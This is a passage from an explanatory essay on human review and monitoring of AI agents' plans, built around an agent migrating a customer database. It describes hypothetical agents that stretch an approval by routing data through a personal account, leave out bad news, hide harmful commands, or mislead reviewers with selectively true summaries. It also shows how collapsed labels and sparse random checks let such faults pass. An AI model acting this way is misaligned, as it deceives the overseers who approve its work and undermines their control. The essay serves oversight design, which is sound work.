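Verification may be easier if it doesn't have to cover every case. *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2026) defines an abstraction meant for a whole family of problems as approximately sound if it is sound for a particular finite set of them. For a general-purpose planner, such an abstraction could still fail on a problem outside that set. But a company moving one database needs the abstraction to hold only for that move, so checking that case would be enough if the agent's description of the two hosts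 was accurate.

### What happens to the approval

If an agent can't fill in an approved plan, it can stop and tell the reviewer, in which case the approval lapses and someone has to give a new one (a later section discusses how). Or it can stretch the approval by doing something different under the same label. For example, if the storage service rejects the file of customer records because it is too large, the agent could send the file through an employee's personal account and still report that it has moved the data.

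Planning theory suggests a way to tell whether the approved plan has changed. Under Bacchus and Yang's definition, a detailed plan refines an abstract one if you get the abstract plan back when you drop the lower-level preconditions and remove every action that is no longer needed. An agent could apply the same test after each change by summarising its new plan at the level of detail the reviewer saw. If the summary differs from what the reviewer approved, the approval no longer applies.

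If the agent sends the data by courier, the summary in phases stays the same but the summary in steps changes. Someone who approved only the phases has therefore let the agent choose any method that wouldn't surprise them. If the agent puts the hand-over before the clean-up, even the phases change, and it has to ask again. This applies even when the new order is safer, since the reviewer can confirm an obvious improvement in seconds.

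When a plan is written in ordinary language, however, the test is only as reliable as the summary. No rule defines which actions count as "clean up the old system", so an agent can describe almost anything it does to the old host in those words, and the summary will match the approved plan. None of the guarantees in this section apply to such a plan unless a person or a program checks it against something more precise. Even a short list of what must be true before and after each phase would help, because software could then compare the agent's commands with it.

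An agent can avoid many failures by working out the commands before it asks for approval, much as Köhn and colleagues' Minecraft system worked out every block, and then showing the reviewer a summary. The reviewer then knows that the agent has found at least one way to carry out the phases, if its assumptions are correct. For the database, the agent could test those assumptions without changing anything, by measuring the free space on the new host and confirming that its passwords work. Some failures will still be possible because conditions can change after the check. For example, the disk may fill up before the work begins.

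## Can a reviewer approve a step without seeing how it will be done?

An agent that works out its commands before asking for approval knows at least one way to carry out the plan. But a reviewer who approves "move the data" has also approved other ways of doing it, and the agent may switch to one of them later. The planner and the reviewer therefore need different claims to be true:

- The planner needs some refinement of the step to reach the goal.
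- A reviewer who leaves the details open needs every permitted refinement to be acceptable.

Suppose the agent could move the data over an encrypted connection, by courier or through a public folder. The planner needs only one method that works. But the reviewer can't safely approve "move the data" while the public folder is still an option, even if the other two methods are secure.

### What a step can lead to

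Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe made the planner's claim precise in 2007, in what they called an angelic semantics for abstract steps. Its main idea is the reachable set, which contains every state that some refinement of the step can produce. (A state is a full list of the facts that hold at one moment.) Olz, Biundo and Bercher (2021), in *Revealing Hidden Preconditions and Effects of Compound HTN Planning Tasks*, use a similar definition. For a step c that starts in state s, the set is

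R = {s′ : some refinement of c can run from s and end in s′}

In their example, a truck has to get from location A to location C. It can drive there directly or go through B, but it ends up at C either way, so the reachable set R contains a single state. "Clean up the old system" has a larger reachable set because the agent can choose what to keep.

The angelic part is an assumption that the planner will choose among these states in its own best interest. If G is the set of goal states, the step can succeed when the two sets overlap:

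R ∩ G ≠ ∅

R is usually hard to work out exactly, so Marthi, Russell and Wolfe use two approximations. An optimistic description is a superset of R, so it includes every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. A pessimistic description is a subset of R, so it includes only reachable states but may miss some. If the optimistic set doesn't overlap the goal, the planner can discard the step without examining its details. If the pessimistic set does overlap the goal, the planner can commit to the step and fill in the details later. If only the optimistic set overlaps the goal, the planner has to examine the details before deciding.

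The reviewer cares about the set of acceptable states, A, and needs all of R to lie inside it:

R ⊆ A

Both descriptions are useful here too, but they prove different things.

| Description | What it shows the planner | What it shows the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic (superset of R) | If it misses G, no refinement reaches the goal | If it lies inside A, every refinement is acceptable |
| Pessimistic (subset of R) | If it overlaps G, some refinement reaches the goal | If any of it lies outside A, some refinement is unacceptable |

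"Optimistic" is a misleading name for a reviewer, because the superset is the cautious description. A step that nobody can carry out also passes the reviewer's test, because its reachable set is empty, so a good plan must also pass the test of whether it can be carried out.

### Cleaning up with and without a limit

Suppose cleaning up always includes erasing the old disks. The agent can decide whether to delete the backups and whether to check the new copy, and it can do these things in any order. The step can then end in four states.

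| Backups | New copy | Can the company still rely on a copy of its records? |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Passed its check | Yes |
| Kept | Has not passed | Yes, the backups |
| Deleted | Passed its check | Yes, the new copy |
| Deleted | Has not passed | No |

If the goal is to get rid of the old disks, all four states achieve it, so the step easily passes the planner's test. It fails the reviewer's test because of the last row.

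The limit "delete no backup before verification" requires the new copy to pass its check before the agent deletes any backup. Adding this limit removes the last row and leaves three acceptable states. If the reviewer is concerned only about losing the records, they can now approve the step without knowing which of the three the agent will choose.

The wording of the limit matters. If "verification" only meant running the check, the agent could run it, see it fail and delete the backups anyway. "Delete" may also be too narrow. If the old hosting company stores the backups, closing the account in step 24 could destroy them without a delete command. A limit on the result, such as "keep a readable backup until the new copy has passed its check", would be safer because it applies whatever commands the agent uses.

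Limits can also make a goal unreachable. If the goal included getting rid of the backups and the new copy failed its check, the agent would have no permitted way to achieve it. It would have to stop and ask, which is presumably what the reviewer would want.

### Working out the possible effects

A real system has far too many states to list by hand. Olz, Lodemann and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Extensive Empirical Evaluation of Inferring Preconditions and Effects of Compound Tasks* that Marthi, Russell and Wolfe gave no procedure for creating or verifying their descriptions. Olz and her colleagues compute something similar, distinguishing guaranteed effects, which hold after every refinement that can run, from possible effects, which hold after at least one. In the clean-up example, erasing the disks is guaranteed and deleting the backups is possible, so a reviewer looking for danger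 needs to see the possible effects.

Computing these effects exactly is as hard as solving a planning problem, and in general the time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A much faster approximation ignores the preconditions of the individual actions. It therefore counts some refinements that could never run, such as one that erases the old disks and then copies files from them. If the descriptions of the individual actions are correct, a reviewer would see every possible effect, and perhaps some that can never occur.

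Listing the effects separately can also cause a false alarm. Even with the limit in place, the agent may delete the backups or leave the new copy unchecked, but it can't do both. A list with one line for each would still suggest that the records could be lost. To avoid this, software has to work out which effects can occur together. Olz and Bercher show in *Can They Come Together?* that this is NP-complete even with the faster approximation, which means no known method is fast in every case. With two facts and a handful of refinements, though, a program could try every refinement.

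### Who makes the choice

Programming theory has names for two ways of treating a choice that a description leaves open. With angelic choice, one assumes that the choice will turn out well if it can. *HTN Representation and Planning*, a textbook chapter, describes a "choose" command that always picks a successful option if there is one. A programmer can write "choose" in a first draft and later replace it with code that finds the right option. With demonic choice, one has to be ready for any option. *Angelic Processes* (2015) notes that Robert Floyd's choice points were angelic, while the choices in Edsger Dijkstra's programs were not.

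In program refinement, programmers turn a specification into working code by narrowing the options it allows. The customer normally has to treat those options as demonic, meaning that the programmer may choose the one that suits the customer least. Someone who orders a program that outputs "any even number" must be able to use whichever even number it produces.

Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, show why a planner needs both ideas. Their robot can put a block down from the left or from the right. If a simplified description leaves out the side, a planner that treats the choice as demonic can't promise that the arm will end up on the left, even though the robot could choose the left. But if the description leaves out whether the arm is holding the block, "place the block" may or may not move it. The robot can't choose which happens, so the planner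 has to allow for both outcomes.

The agent chooses how to clean up, so that choice is angelic for the agent and demonic for the reviewer, who doesn't control it. *Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism* (2016) describes the demon's choices as "beyond our control", so calling a choice demonic doesn't mean that the agent is hostile. Neither the agent nor the reviewer controls whether the new copy passes its check, so that is demonic for both of them.

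One could object that this standard is too strict. People who hire a plumber to fix a tap trust the plumber to pick a normal method, without asking whether every conceivable method would be acceptable. They rely on the weaker claim that the method the plumber will actually choose is acceptable, which a good track record can support. This is probably enough for an agent too when the job is small and easy to reverse.

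The strict standard can also become absurd if taken literally. Srivastava and colleagues describe a robot that empties a dishwasher using a model that leaves out the path and speed of its arm. To cover every possible outcome, the model would have to include broken dishes all over the kitchen as a possible result whenever the arm moved. A plan in ordinary English would have the same problem if it permitted everything its words could mean. Blanket assent narrows the permitted refinements to the ordinary ones, but the agent still has to judge what is ordinary. The every-refinement test therefore makes sense for a few outcomes bad enough to rule out altogether, such as losing all copies of the customer records.

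### Harm before the end

The reachable set contains only final states, so it misses harm that is over by the end, such as the public folder in phase 2. It can also miss the backup fault. If the agent deletes the backups before checking the new copy, and the copy passes, the final state is acceptable. But until the check, the company had no copy it could rely on, and was lucky that the new one passed.

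The reviewer's test therefore has to cover whole sequences of states. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, define a trace property as a set of allowed sequences. (Their "trace" is any possible run of a system, not only the record of a finished one.) A system satisfies the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set. One of their examples is a rule that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. For the database move, a reviewer could require that

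at every moment t, Readers(t) ⊆ {old host, new host}

where Readers(t) is everyone and everything able to read the records at that moment. Command 162 breaks this rule, and deleting the folder later doesn't repair it.

*Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018) treats an abstract step in a robot's plan as a set of paths, such as all those that stay inside one region and end in another. Similarly, "Move the data" could stand for every sequence of actions that keeps the records private and ends with the data on the new host.

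Reviewers could misread their upper bound on a step's cost. The bound means that at least one method of doing the step costs no more than that amount, but it doesn't limit the cost of the other methods. If using the folder costs $20 and a courier costs $180, "at most $20" is a correct bound for a planner looking for the cheapest method. A reviewer who took it for a spending limit could be wrong by $160. The reviewer needs the highest cost of any permitted method, which is the top of a range like those Haddawy and colleagues use.

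### Facts the description leaves out

Neither test can use a fact missing from the high-level description, so the rule about readers doesn't help if the description leaves out who can read the records.

Srivastava and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. When their robot puts down a block, it may obstruct others, but working out which ones takes a lot of geometry. They therefore state only that the action may add some obstructions, and leave the details to a separate program. A plan could include a similar warning, such as "upload the file to a storage folder (may change who can read the records, not yet worked out)". The reviewer would then know to ask about access or set a limit on it. But someone must first realise that access is worth tracking.

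### Rules that a permitted choice can break

A trace property is a rule that each run obeys or breaks on its own, so if every run in a set obeys it, every run in a subset does too. An agent can therefore narrow its options without breaking such a rule. Narrowing them can break some security rules, because those rules concern how the possible runs compare with one another. Clarkson and Schneider call these more general rules hyperproperties.

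In one example, a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, h. The rule is that its possible outputs must not depend on h.

| System | Possible outputs if h = 0 | Possible outputs if h = 1 | Obeys the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May output 0, 1 or h | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Always outputs h | 0 | 1 | No |

The system that always outputs the secret h is a refinement of the other, since it does only what the other was allowed to do. But anyone who sees its output learns h. This problem is known as the "refinement paradox" (Kammüller, 2024, *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*).

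Something similar could happen in the database move. Suppose the plan says "send a test email to any 100 customers", and the company doesn't want the choice of customers to reveal anything about their debts. The agent could always pick the 100 who owe the most, perhaps because their records are convenient for testing. Anyone who knew this could then tell from the list who was in debt. A reviewer who checked each possible list separately would not find the problem, because the plan allows any list of 100.

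One solution is a stricter rule that still holds after refinement. Clarkson and Schneider discuss observational determinism, which requires runs that look the same to an outsider at the start to keep looking the same, whatever the secrets are. "Email the 100 customers with the lowest account numbers" would satisfy this rule if account numbers aren't secret. Another solution is to restrict how the agent may narrow its options. Mantel (2001) designed forms of refinement that preserve rules about information flow. Most limits a reviewer is likely to set, such as those on spending, deletion or access, are trace properties, so they don't have this problem.

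### Limits that software can enforce

Planning programs usually choose from a fixed list of methods, so their designers can work out what a step might lead to. An agent built on a language model can run any command its permissions allow, even one that violates the plan. A limit written in the plan is therefore guaranteed only if something outside the agent enforces it.

The easiest limits to enforce are what Clarkson and Schneider call safety properties. A monitor can detect a violation after a finite number of steps, but nothing that happens later can put it right, so the monitor has to block the command before it runs. To enforce the limit on backups, the monitor needs to record only whether the new copy has passed its check. The company could also withhold permission to delete the backups or close the hosting account until the copy passes. That protects the backups from any commands the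 agent might try, including ones nobody thought of, as long as the agent has no other way to destroy them.

"Delete the storage folder when you have finished with it" is harder to enforce because the agent could always delete the folder later, so it never definitely breaks the instruction. If the instruction sets a deadline, such as two hours after the upload, software can report the violation or delete the folder itself once that time has passed.

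A single run can't show whether the list of test emails reveals who is in debt, so software could run the step on two test databases that differ only in the customers' debts. If the lists differ, the agent has broken the stricter rule, though the agent may still break it with other data even when the lists match.

Software can also check a step in advance if the agent submits the exact commands and can't run any others. The step can then be carried out in only one way, so a program with accurate descriptions of the commands can work out its effects, including any that occur partway through. This doesn't work if one of the commands runs a script that the agent can still change.

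Other limits are only promises. No program can fully check "use a sensible method" or "nothing else will be affected", because neither specifies which facts to watch. A precise limit is also only a promise if the agent alone reports whether it has kept to it. A reviewer might reasonably accept such promises for preparing the new host, where mistakes are easy to undo, but not for deleting the backups.

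## Do expandable plans help?

When no software enforces a limit, the reviewer has to look at some of the details. An expandable plan should make this easier. It starts as a few collapsed steps, and the reviewer clicks on a step to see the details under it. Designers call this drill-down. All 600 commands of the database plan are available, but the reviewer sees only the ones they ask for. In theory, this makes the plan both readable and complete.

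### Ways to show part of a plan

Shneiderman (1996), in *The Eyes Have It*, summarized the usual approach as "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". He printed the line once for each project in which he had rediscovered it, so it reflects a designer's experience rather than an experimental result. A reviewer of the database plan would start with the five phases, zoom in on one, filter out the uninteresting lines and open whatever remains. Filtering is especially useful because it works across phases, so it could show every step that affects copies of the customer records.

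The simplest expandable design is an outline with headings that readers can open and close. An overview-plus-detail display keeps a small map of the whole document beside the full text. A fisheye view uses a single display, with full detail near the reader's focus and less further away.

Furnas (1986), in *Generalized Fisheye Views*, gave a formula for choosing what a fisheye view shows. If the reader's focus is y, their degree of interest in any other item x is

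DOI(x | y) = API(x) − D(x, y)

where API(x) is the item's importance before anyone picks a focus ("a priori importance") and D(x, y) is its distance from the focus. In a tree, Furnas measures distance by counting links. He treats items as less important the further they are from the top, so the score is minus the sum of two counts, the links from x to y and the links from x to the top. The display shows every item that scores above some threshold.

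Suppose a reviewer of the database plan focuses on step 9, "upload the file to a storage folder".

| Lines | Links to step 9 | Links to the top | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan's title | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Phase 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Step 9 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| The 4 other phases | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| The 5 other steps in phase 2 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| The 20 commands under step 9 | 1 | 3 | −4 |
| The 24 steps in other phases | 4 | 2 | −6 |
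| The 100 other commands in phase 2 | 3 | 3 | −6 |
| The 480 commands in other phases | 5 | 3 | −8 |

Showing everything that scores −4 or more gives a view of 32 lines. Command 162, which opens the folder to anyone with the link, appears only because the reviewer happened to focus on step 9.

The backup fault is harder to see. Steps 22 and 26 are in different phases, so they are four links apart, and no 32-line view centred on a single step shows both. Lowering the threshold to −6 would show both but lengthen the view to 156 lines. Furnas notes that a designer can also set the importance of each item separately. If the agent added two points to every step that erases data or checks a copy, steps 22, 23 and 26 would appear in the view from step 9, which would then have 35 lines and contain both faults.

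Furnas tested fisheye views on 20 people, who had to say which of two parts of an unfamiliar botanical classification came first. They were right 52% of the time with two ordinary 22-line windows, about what guessing would give, and 75% of the time with two fisheye views. He says the fisheye views did better simply because they contained the structural information that the question required.

Later experiments also found some benefits. In *Evaluating a Fisheye View of Source Code* (Jakobsen and Hornbæk, 2006), 16 participants worked faster with a fisheye view of a program than with an ordinary one, though the results varied. In *An Initial Examination of Ease of Use for 2D and 3D Information*, people searched existing categories of web content faster with a graph of the whole collection beside a list than with two conventional browsers, one of them a collapsible tree. But in most of these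 tasks people knew what they were looking for, whereas plan reviewers often don't.

### What readers miss

Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2003) studied reading more directly in *Reading Patterns and Usability in Visualizations of Electronic Documents*. Twenty computer science students read papers of 8 to 14 pages as plain scrolling text, in a fisheye view, and with an overview beside the text. The fisheye view kept headings, abstracts and the first and last paragraphs of each section readable, and shrank most of the rest until the reader clicked on it. After reading one paper, the students wrote an essay about it from memory and answered six questions they hadn't been told to expect. With another paper, they had the questions in front of them and looked up the answers.

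| | Plain text | Fisheye | Overview and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reading for the essay | 44.4 minutes | 37.4 minutes | 44.5 minutes |
| Essay grade (0 to 4) | 2.00 | 1.95 | 2.47 |
| Unexpected questions answered correctly (out of 6) | 4.20 | 3.42 | 4.58 |
| Time to look up each answer | 5.9 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 7.1 minutes |

Readers using the fisheye view spent 16% less time reading than those using plain text, and their essays were about as good. But they did worse on the unexpected questions, which are the closest match to finding a fault in a plan, since a reviewer doesn't know beforehand what the fault will be about.

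These readers opened about 90% of the collapsed sections on average, but kept them on screen for about 30% less time than readers using the other two designs did. Nine of the 20 said they disliked depending on an algorithm to decide what was readable, but its choices affected how long they looked. Hornbæk and Frøkjær suggest that people assume a section is unimportant because it starts out collapsed, and don't revise that opinion when they read it. If so, a record that a reviewer opened step 9 is poor evidence that they read its commands carefully.

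The overview did better, and 19 of the 20 students preferred it. Its effect on essays is less certain than the table suggests. One of the researchers graded the essays without knowing which display each student had used. *Reading of Electronic Documents* (2001), the researchers' earlier account of the experiment, reports that the students also graded a sample of the essays, and that those grades showed no significant difference between the displays.

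Students took 20% longer to look up answers with the overview than with plain text, mainly because they kept exploring after finding one. Hornbæk and Frøkjær consider much of this exploring unnecessary. But the students also found about 10% more of the passages that answered a question, even though only a third of the questions had more than one such passage. That extra exploring could help a reviewer, because someone who has found the deletion in step 22 still needs to come across the check in step 26.

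### Short notices with a link to the rest

Most people reviewing a plan have less reason to read thoroughly than students about to write an essay, so privacy policies may be a better guide. Some companies publish a layered policy, a one-page summary with a link to the full text. For *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues (2009) gave 749 internet users one policy each and asked them questions about it.

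For the three companies whose policies were tested in both full and layered form, about 95% of people given the full policy knew that the site used cookies, compared with 78% of those given the layered one. A question about telemarketing was much harder. About 35% answered correctly with the full policy, taking around seven minutes, and 28% with the layered policy, taking just under six. Guessing among the three possible answers would have produced 33%. The format made no significant difference on a question about sharing email addresses.

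The researchers didn't publish how many people clicked through to the full policy, but they infer from the wrong answers that few did. Another format, Privacy Finder, normally shows the main points with links that expand the details. People rarely expanded them in earlier tests, so the researchers put everything on one page for this study. With that page, 61% answered the telemarketing question correctly, although it also helped that the format requires companies to state whether they telemarket.

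Whether readers find an answer can depend heavily on what the short version includes. For one question, people had to say whether the policy linked to a form for leaving the company's marketing list. One layered policy described the link on its first page, and 92% answered correctly, in an average of 2.2 minutes. Another included an invitation to "use our Web form" but didn't explain what the form was for, and only 18% answered correctly. The policies also differed in other ways, but readers who needed the second link had little reason to click on it.

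Even so, people rated the layered policies slightly easier to understand than the other formats. A short plan with everything else behind a link could likewise satisfy reviewers without informing them any better.

### Why the wrong step stays closed

*Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) explains this behaviour by comparing people looking for information with animals looking for food. An animal can't search everywhere, so it follows a scent. People likewise use visible cues, such as a link's wording, to judge what lies behind it, and they follow the links that seem to offer the most for the effort.

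The rule for deciding which steps to open compares the value of looking with the time it takes, but a reviewer has to estimate that value from the label. "Upload the file to a storage folder" sounds routine. A reviewer might guess that the step has a one in a thousand chance of containing a flaw, which would waste ten hours and which they would spot 70% of the time. Opening the step then seems worth about 25 seconds, but reading its twenty commands takes a quarter of an hour. Leaving it closed is sensible given that estimate, even though the label is misleading, so reviewers are more likely to miss a bad detail when its label sounds routine.

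Furnas (1997) argues in *Effective View Navigation* that a large structure needs small views, short paths and a discoverable route to any target if people are to find their way around it. Collapsible plans easily meet the first two requirements, since a reviewer sees five phases and can reach any command in two clicks. A discoverable route is harder to provide because five short labels can't describe 600 commands. According to *Evaluating and Understanding View Navigation*, a set of university lecture notes, a link's label must be small but still describe everything reachable through it, not just the next item.

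### Labels that carry the worst effect

A label doesn't have to describe every command if it mentions the one the reviewer would most want to know about. Suppose software rates the severity of each command's effects. The label of a step could then state the most severe effect found under it, and the label of a phase the most severe effect found in any of its steps:

| Ordinary label | Label with the worst effect |
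|---|---|
| Move the data | Move the data (anyone with the link can read the customer records during the transfer) |
| Clean up the old system | Clean up the old system (deletes the last backups before the check on the new copy) |

The software should take the maximum because an average would hide command 162 among the 119 harmless commands in phase 2. But rating each command separately would not produce the label for phase 4, since deleting an old backup is normally harmless. The software also has to track which good copies remain as the plan proceeds.

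False alarms accumulate as warnings are passed up from commands to steps and phases. If the software wrongly flags 1% of harmless commands, a step with 20 harmless commands has an 18% chance of showing a false warning, and a phase with 120 has a 70% chance (1 − 0.99¹²⁰). Reviewers would soon learn to ignore warnings that appear on most phases. To keep the chance for a phase down to 5%, the software could wrongly flag only about one harmless command in 2,300. A label that shows only the worst effect also hides the second-worst, so it should say how many other serious effects there are.

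The evidence for such labels is indirect. In experiments with tree browsers, people found their targets faster when the labels gave strong clues. The 92% and 18% figures in the privacy study are consistent with this. Reviewers in the invoice experiment by Hossain and colleagues also approved fewer harmful requests when the prompt stated what the action would do. But nobody seems to have put warnings on the collapsed steps of a plan and counted the faults that reviewers caught.

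Hornbæk and Frøkjær's results suggest that an easier change would be to show the riskiest steps already open. Readers spent more time on text that was readable at the start, so the default view should contain the lines that most need reading. An agent could leave step 22 open and keep the preparation of the new host closed. This depends on the same risk ratings as the labels, but wrongly rating a step as risky adds only a few lines to read.

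### What current tools offer

Agents' plans often have less structure than these designs need. *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, a developer's examination from December 2025, found that the plan was a text file with no further structure, though Anthropic may have changed the format since. The model's instructions called for a plan "concise enough to scan quickly, but detailed enough to execute effectively". The same text therefore had to suit both the reviewer and the executor, a conflict that a plan hierarchy could avoid.

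Magentic-UI, the web agent from the aquarium experiment, and a similar system called Cocoa show the plan as a list of steps. Users can add, edit and remove steps, according to *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026). A list shows the order of the steps but not which steps depend on others.

He, Kim and colleagues built a prototype, AMBIPOM, that shows the plan as a graph. Each box is a subtask, and an arrow between two boxes means one uses the other's output. Users can collapse and expand parts of the display. They can also merge several boxes into one or split a box in two, either themselves or with a language model.

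Collapsing steps changes only what the user sees, while merging them changes the plan that the agents carry out, though the two may look alike on screen. In a test on arithmetic problems, plans still gave the right answer 86% of the time after a model merged subtasks that ran one after another, but never after it merged subtasks that ran side by side. A reviewer who merges steps just to shorten a plan could make it fail.

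Thirteen people at an industrial research lab each used the AMBIPOM prototype to repair eight plans that could contain errors, four with all its features and four with a basic version. The basic version let them edit individual boxes and comment on the whole plan, but not merge, split, or comment on a selected part. People produced slightly better plans with the basic version, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Merging and splitting did take less mental effort than making the same changes by hand, and commenting on a selected part took fewer rounds of conversation.

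The two versions had similar displays, so the study can't show whether collapsing steps helps. It does show that making a plan easier to work with doesn't necessarily make it better. People also inspected intermediate results carefully early in the sessions but later accepted plausible ones without checking.

A graph would help with the database plan only if it had an arrow showing that deleting the backups should depend on the check. The agent can delete the backups without using any output from the check, so the graph would have no arrow between the two steps, and a reviewer would have to notice that it was missing.

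### The choice of what to open

Expandable plans mostly replace the choice between a short plan and a complete one with the choice of which steps to open. Reviewers usually have to make that choice from the labels alone.

How much an expandable plan helps depends on its labels. Suppose a reviewer who opens step 9 has a 60% chance of noticing command 162. If they open five of the 30 steps at random, their chance of catching the fault is only 10%. If an otherwise identical plan has a warning on step 9's label that leads nine reviewers in ten to open it, the chance rises to 54%. If the label says "anyone with the link can read the customer records", a reviewer hardly needs to open the step.

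Expandable plans are most useful to reviewers who already have a question. A reviewer who wants to know who can read the folder can find out in two clicks, instead of searching through 600 commands or trusting the agent's summary. Expandable plans do much less for a reviewer who suspects nothing, which may be why the linked overview that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested didn't help people catch more errors.

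## Who should decide what the reviewer sees?

Labels and default views influence what reviewers look at, so whoever writes them has a lot of power over what gets approved. That is usually the planner. A company could instead let the reviewer choose, give the choice to a separate AI system that reads the whole plan, or have two AI systems argue about the plan in front of the reviewer.

### Letting the planner report on itself

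The planner is the obvious choice because only it can report why it chose a storage folder over a direct connection, which alternatives it rejected, and what it expects to happen afterwards. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, argue that if a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, it should tell its supervisors what those consequences are. But they add that training is likely to reward the answer that sounds plausible to a supervisor over the one the model believes.

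An agent trained on whether people approve its plans may therefore behave as if it wanted approval and leave out bad news. In theory, leaving it out can fail, by an argument that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Suppose plans come in five equally common kinds, which cause an average of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours of damage. The planner knows which kind it has written and can prove it or stay silent, but it can't lie. The less damage the reviewer expects, the more likely they are to approve.

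If every planner stayed silent, the reviewer would expect 20 hours of damage. Planners with 0-hour and 10-hour plans would do better to prove their lower figures. Once they do, the undisclosed plans average 30 hours, so a planner with a 20-hour plan should disclose too. The remaining plans then average 35 hours, so a planner with a 30-hour plan also has a reason to disclose. Only the 40-hour plans are left, so the reviewer can infer 40 hours of damage from silence.

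This works only if the reviewer can check the planner's claims, treats silence as bad news, and knows that the planner has the information. A reviewer can check the claim "only two machines can read the folder" against command 162. But a planner that never thought about access will also say nothing about it, so the reviewer can't tell whether silence is concealment or oversight.

People also tend to be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple version of this game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback. In the example above, a reviewer who always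 assumes 25 hours of damage when the planner is silent would underestimate the damage from the 30-hour and 40-hour plans.

Plan reviewers rarely get feedback about omissions, because they may never hear about an omitted risk if the plan goes well. One remedy is to make omissions easier to notice. An article on VoxEU about voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers to "understand the sound of silence". A company could help reviewers with a form that includes the question "Who can read the records during the move?", because they would notice a blank answer more easily than a missing sentence.

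### How true statements can mislead

A planner who decides which facts come to light can sway even a fully sceptical reviewer. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) give the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a case but must report the full result to a judge. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and draws the correct conclusions from the result, yet the prosecutor still wins more convictions than there are guilty defendants.

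The same numbers work for plans. Suppose 30% of plans are good, and the reviewer approves a plan if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. With no further information, the reviewer rejects everything. With complete information, the reviewer approves the good 30%. The planner can do better with a test that all good plans pass, along with a share x of the bad ones. The chance that a plan is good if it passes is then

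0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7x)

This is at least one half as long as 0.7x ≤ 0.3, so the planner can let x be as high as 3/7. The share of plans that pass is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

The reviewer therefore approves 60% of plans, even though they know that only 30% of all plans are good. No truthful test can lead to more approvals, because at least half of the approved plans must be good and all the good plans are already approved.

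A summary format could have this effect even if every line in the summaries is true. Suppose there are 100 plans, of which 30 are good, 40 delete something they shouldn't, and 30 expose private data. The planner's summaries always list deletions but never mention access. The reviewer sees the 40 dangerous deletions and rejects those plans. The other 60 look alike, and half are good, so the reviewer approves them all. The reviewer makes 70 correct decisions out of 100, the same number as if they had rejected every plan unread.

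A stricter reviewer is harder to exploit. If 30% of plans are good and the reviewer requires a 90% chance that a plan is good, the planner can win approval for at most 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or 33%, of its plans. But in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the planner gains from providing information only if the reviewer would otherwise say no. If 95% of plans are good and the reviewer requires 90%, the planner can get every plan approved without revealing anything. Reviewers are thus most vulnerable to vague plans from agents with a good record.

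The two theories suggest different remedies. Scepticism works against a planner that hides what it knows. But if the planner chooses which facts its summaries cover, the company should make that choice instead, for example by requiring every summary to cover both access and deletion.

### Letting reviewers look where they like

Reviewers know what the company must not lose, which is a good reason to let them choose which commands to open. The planner's labels can still mislead them in that choice, unless they pick commands at random.

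Random checks are a poor way to find a single fault. A reviewer who opens 20 of the database plan's 600 commands at random has a 20 ÷ 600, or 3.3%, chance of finding the one that gives strangers access to the folder. To have a 95% chance, they would need to open 570. If 30 of the commands are bad, each command they open has about a 95% chance of being harmless, so opening 20 gives them a chance of roughly 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of finding at least one bad command. Opening 60 would raise that chance above 95%.

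Random checks are therefore good for catching mistakes that an agent repeats, such as writing a password into every script or using the wrong time zone in every export. They won't catch the backup fault, because even a reviewer who opens command 421 will see an ordinary deletion.

They can also discourage an agent from hiding things. Suppose an agent gains g from a forbidden shortcut if nobody notices, loses F if somebody does, and faces a probability s of being caught. The shortcut doesn't pay if

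s × F > (1 − s) × g

With s at 1 in 30, the loss has to be more than 29 times the gain. This is less demanding if the agent hides commands repeatedly, because it is then much more likely to be caught. An agent that hides one bad command in each of 100 plans has a 97% chance of being caught at least once (1 − (29/30)¹⁰⁰), and the company can then retrain it or stop using it. The checks have to be unpredictable, because an agent could learn to avoid the steps that reviewers always open.

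Deterrence has no effect on honest mistakes. It works only if training has made the agent sensitive to the risk of being caught, and it can't restore the records if the agent destroys them before it is caught.

### A separate system that reads everything

A separate AI monitor can read all 600 commands, and it has no plan of its own to get approved. It still has to recognise which details matter. AgentMonBench, a benchmark that Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, published in October 2026, tests this ability on software projects. The monitor has to find consequential choices that a person should check but that the agent may not have brought to anyone's attention. The benchmark has three sets of 100 examples:

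- **SpecGAP:** The researchers delete several requirements from a project's documentation but leave the code that implements them. The monitor has to find the behaviour that the document no longer mentions.
- **SilentSwap:** The documentation is complete, but the researchers change five behaviours in the code without making any existing test fail. For example, a program that used to count only exact answers as correct might now accept similar ones.
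- **FeedbackTrace:** The monitor reads a real coding session that stops just before the user objected to something. It has to name the decision that most needed the user's confirmation and cite the evidence.

FeedbackTrace comes closest to plan review. Given the raw record of a session, eight models scored 0.26 to 0.51 out of 1 for naming the right decision, and they cited at least one relevant piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. Sun and colleagues wrote software that groups the record by task and links each action to the request behind it and the response that followed. With the record organized this way, all eight models cited relevant evidence more often (37% to 61%), and seven scored higher for naming the right decision.

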